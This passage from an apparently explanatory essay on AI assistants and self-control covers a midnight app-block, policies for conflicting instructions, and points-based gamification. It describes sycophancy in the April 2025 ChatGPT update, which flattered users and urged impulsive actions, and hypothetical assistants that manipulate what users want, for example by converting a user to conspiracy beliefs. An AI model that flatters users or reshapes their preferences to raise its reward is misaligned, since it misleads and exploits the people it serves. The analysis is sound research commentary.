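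These were laypeople judging imaginary cases, so we can infer little from the percentages about midnight requests in particular. The results do suggest that a reversal is weak evidence of a self-control problem. Asking again helps with random reversals. If someone gives their usual answer 85 percent of the time, the majority of three answers matches it 94 percent of the time. Asking again doesn't help with an impulse if the assistant asks all three times at midnight.

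### Whose instruction to follow

A designer could avoid estimating p every night by deciding in advance which instruction takes priority. The simplest policy is to obey the latest one. Its defenders can point out that the midnight user is an adult choosing how to spend their own evening, and Gul and Pesendorfer's objection to guarding the interests of former selves supports them. But under this policy, the block can't protect the user from the impulses it was meant to stop.

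Lawyers have a similar dispute over fiduciaries, people such as trustees and doctors whom the law requires to treat another person with loyalty and care. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) explain that courts can read loyalty as obedience to instructions or as service to the person's best interests. They favour best interests for AI, because nobody can write instructions that cover everything a complex system might do. Their example is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. Like the ten-minute wait, this follows the user's instruction but leaves time to undo it.

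A duty to serve someone's best interests could also become a licence to overrule them. For time inconsistency, Benthall and Shekman describe a more modest role, as an adviser who helps people weigh the long term. They suggest that a system could learn what a person values by assuming one level of patience, then give advice that assumes more patience. Skalse and Abate's results count against this method, so the adviser would need evidence beyond everyday behaviour, such as binding choices made in advance.

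Honouring the earlier plan avoids that inference, but plans can be bad too. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) adapt an example from Parfit about a man who most wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable. They call a related danger reward lock-in, in which a system keeps enforcing the preferences it first learned. A block that ends at seven in the morning carries little of this risk compared with a standing instruction to refuse fast food for ever.

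A third possibility is to follow what the person would endorse on reflection. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build this into a proposal for systems that influence people's preferences over long periods. The system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it should not widen the conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
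- Reflective endorsement: looking back, the person should not reject how things went.
- Bounded influence: it may shift the person's preferences only so far and so fast, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make the person's factual errors worse.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

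The last constraint favours waiting at midnight, since the user can still open the app at ten past twelve but can't get back an hour of sleep. The others are harder to apply. Kanwal and Tran present an untested mathematical sketch and leave open how to measure conflict or influence and how much of either to allow. Reflective endorsement also depends on when the user looks back. They may resent the refusal at one in the morning, be grateful for it at breakfast, and be tired of the arrangement after a month.

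Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences can settle such cases. They argue that matching a person's preferences works for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, but that an assistant that helps someone for years will meet preferences that conflict or change. If the person has only learned something new, the assistant can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. But if their values have changed, neither the old values nor the new ones reflect better information. They propose that assistants follow an agreed ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits uncertainty, leaves hard choices to the person, and sometimes puts the person's values ahead of an immediate request.

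At midnight, this ideal supports unblocking the app out of respect for the user's autonomy, but also keeping it blocked out of respect for the values behind the plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society would have to settle the details, and suggest training assistants on people's judgements of good assistance. Those judgements may also change from week to week, as the kidney choices did.

The user can settle part of this by setting the rule in advance: "After eleven, make me wait ten minutes. If I mention my children, open the app at once. Changes to this rule start tomorrow." Changes to Allcott and colleagues' screen-time limits also took effect only the next day. From the rule, the assistant learns how the user weighs the two harms, which it would otherwise have to guess. But the user has to predict their own behavior, and may get it wrong. John's savers chose penalties too small to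 hold them to their plans, and a naive user may choose a delay too short to help, or none.

| Policy | If the assistant misjudges the user's motive | Manipulation | Loss of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest instruction | No judgement needed, but every impulse succeeds | Whoever can sway the user at midnight gets their way | The evening plan has no force |
| Honour the earlier plan | No judgement needed, but good reasons fail | Whoever shapes the plan controls what follows | Severe if the plan has no end date |
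| Follow a reflective judgement | Mistakes persist until the person looks back | The assistant may shape the judgement it asks for | The assistant decides which moment counts as reflective |
| Let the user set the rule | Fewer guesses, but the rule may not fit the case | Default settings can steer the user's choice | Small if the user can change the rule with some delay |

A rule set by the user, with a short delay as the default, seems the best starting point for a block that lasts one night. The user has agreed to any restriction in advance, and a mistake makes them wait ten minutes.

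### When the assistant changes what people want

An assistant can also influence what its user wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and who later asks it to help her order some. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

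In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. By Bob's original standards, the first exposure is worth −100. It turns him into a believer, and by his new standards each further exposure is worth 100. A system that adds up his satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help. A system that looks one step ahead will offer clickbait, because the user's disappointment comes later. Looking further ahead lets the system account for that disappointment, but also makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing.

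Carroll and colleagues' most cautious objective lets the assistant act only if every version of the person rates the result at least as good as having no assistant. This resembles the Pareto criterion across selves and has the same drawback. If the user at midnight would rather have the app open, the assistant could never have blocked it. Carroll and colleagues still expect acceptable compromises to be possible, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

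### OpenAI's sycophancy episode

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. OpenAI explains there that it trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new model validated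 people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead based on the users' approval. It finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the old version the next day. It has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user metrics look good.

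This is the company's own early assessment, and the company changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't show present bias, since people may enjoy flattery and never regret it. But an assistant trained on ratings given at midnight would learn to unblock the app, and one trained on ratings given mid-workout would learn to stop suggesting exercise.

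OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that a system can also raise long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies people. The law might eventually add pressure. Benthall and Shekman imagine a court applying a "prudent user rule" to an addictive social media service, under which the service would be negligent if it treated engagement as a measure of users' best interests. They describe the law here as unsettled.

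### Making the immediate reward match the long-run value

An assistant could also try to make the plan more attractive at the moment of temptation, so that it has to refuse the person's later wishes less often. *Gamification of Behavior Change* describes a mathematical theory, published by Lieder and colleagues in 2019, that underlies point systems for to-do list apps. According to the theory, the app should counteract present bias by awarding points immediately, in proportion to how much an action raises or lowers the person's total future happiness.

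Potential shaping, which changes the rewards along the way but not which plan is best, is one way to calculate such points. Each situation has a value equal to the highest undiscounted total reward still available from it. The points for a step are the value of the new situation minus the value of the old one. In the gym example, the value is 13 before the person decides about the membership, 14 at the door, 30 after the exercise, and 0 once no rewards remain.

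| Step | Well-being | Points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 | 14 − 13 = 1 | 0 |
| Decline the membership | 0 | 0 − 13 = −13 | −13 |
| Exercise | −16 | 30 − 14 = 16 | 0 |
| Go home from the door | 0 | 0 − 14 = −14 | −14 |
| Receive the benefit | 30 | 0 − 30 = −30 | 0 |

With the points included, each step of the best plan has an immediate total of 0, and each departure from it has a negative total. Even a person who cared only about the present moment would therefore buy the membership and exercise. Nobody can game the system for extra points, because the points on every route total −13. The points change when a person feels the consequences but not which plan is best.

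Points can work even if people care less about them than about real effort. At the door, where the benefit has half weight, exercising is worth −1 plus the value of one point to the person, and going home is worth minus the value of 14 points. Exercising wins if a point is worth more than 1/15 of a unit of well-being. Less formal designs work on a similar principle. *Behavior Change Support Systems for Self-Treating Procrastination*, an analysis of apps sold in app stores, notes that splitting a project into tasks makes each finished task satisfying in itself. The analysis covers how the apps are designed, not whether they reduce procrastination.

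Unlike a block, points leave the user free to ignore them, but the designer still needs to know what the user values. Suppose the designer believes exercise will benefit this person by 30, when the real benefit is 10. The whole session would leave them 6 worse off, and without points they would rightly go home. With points that count as much as well-being, exercising feels like −10 at the door and going home feels like −14, so the points push them to exercise anyway.
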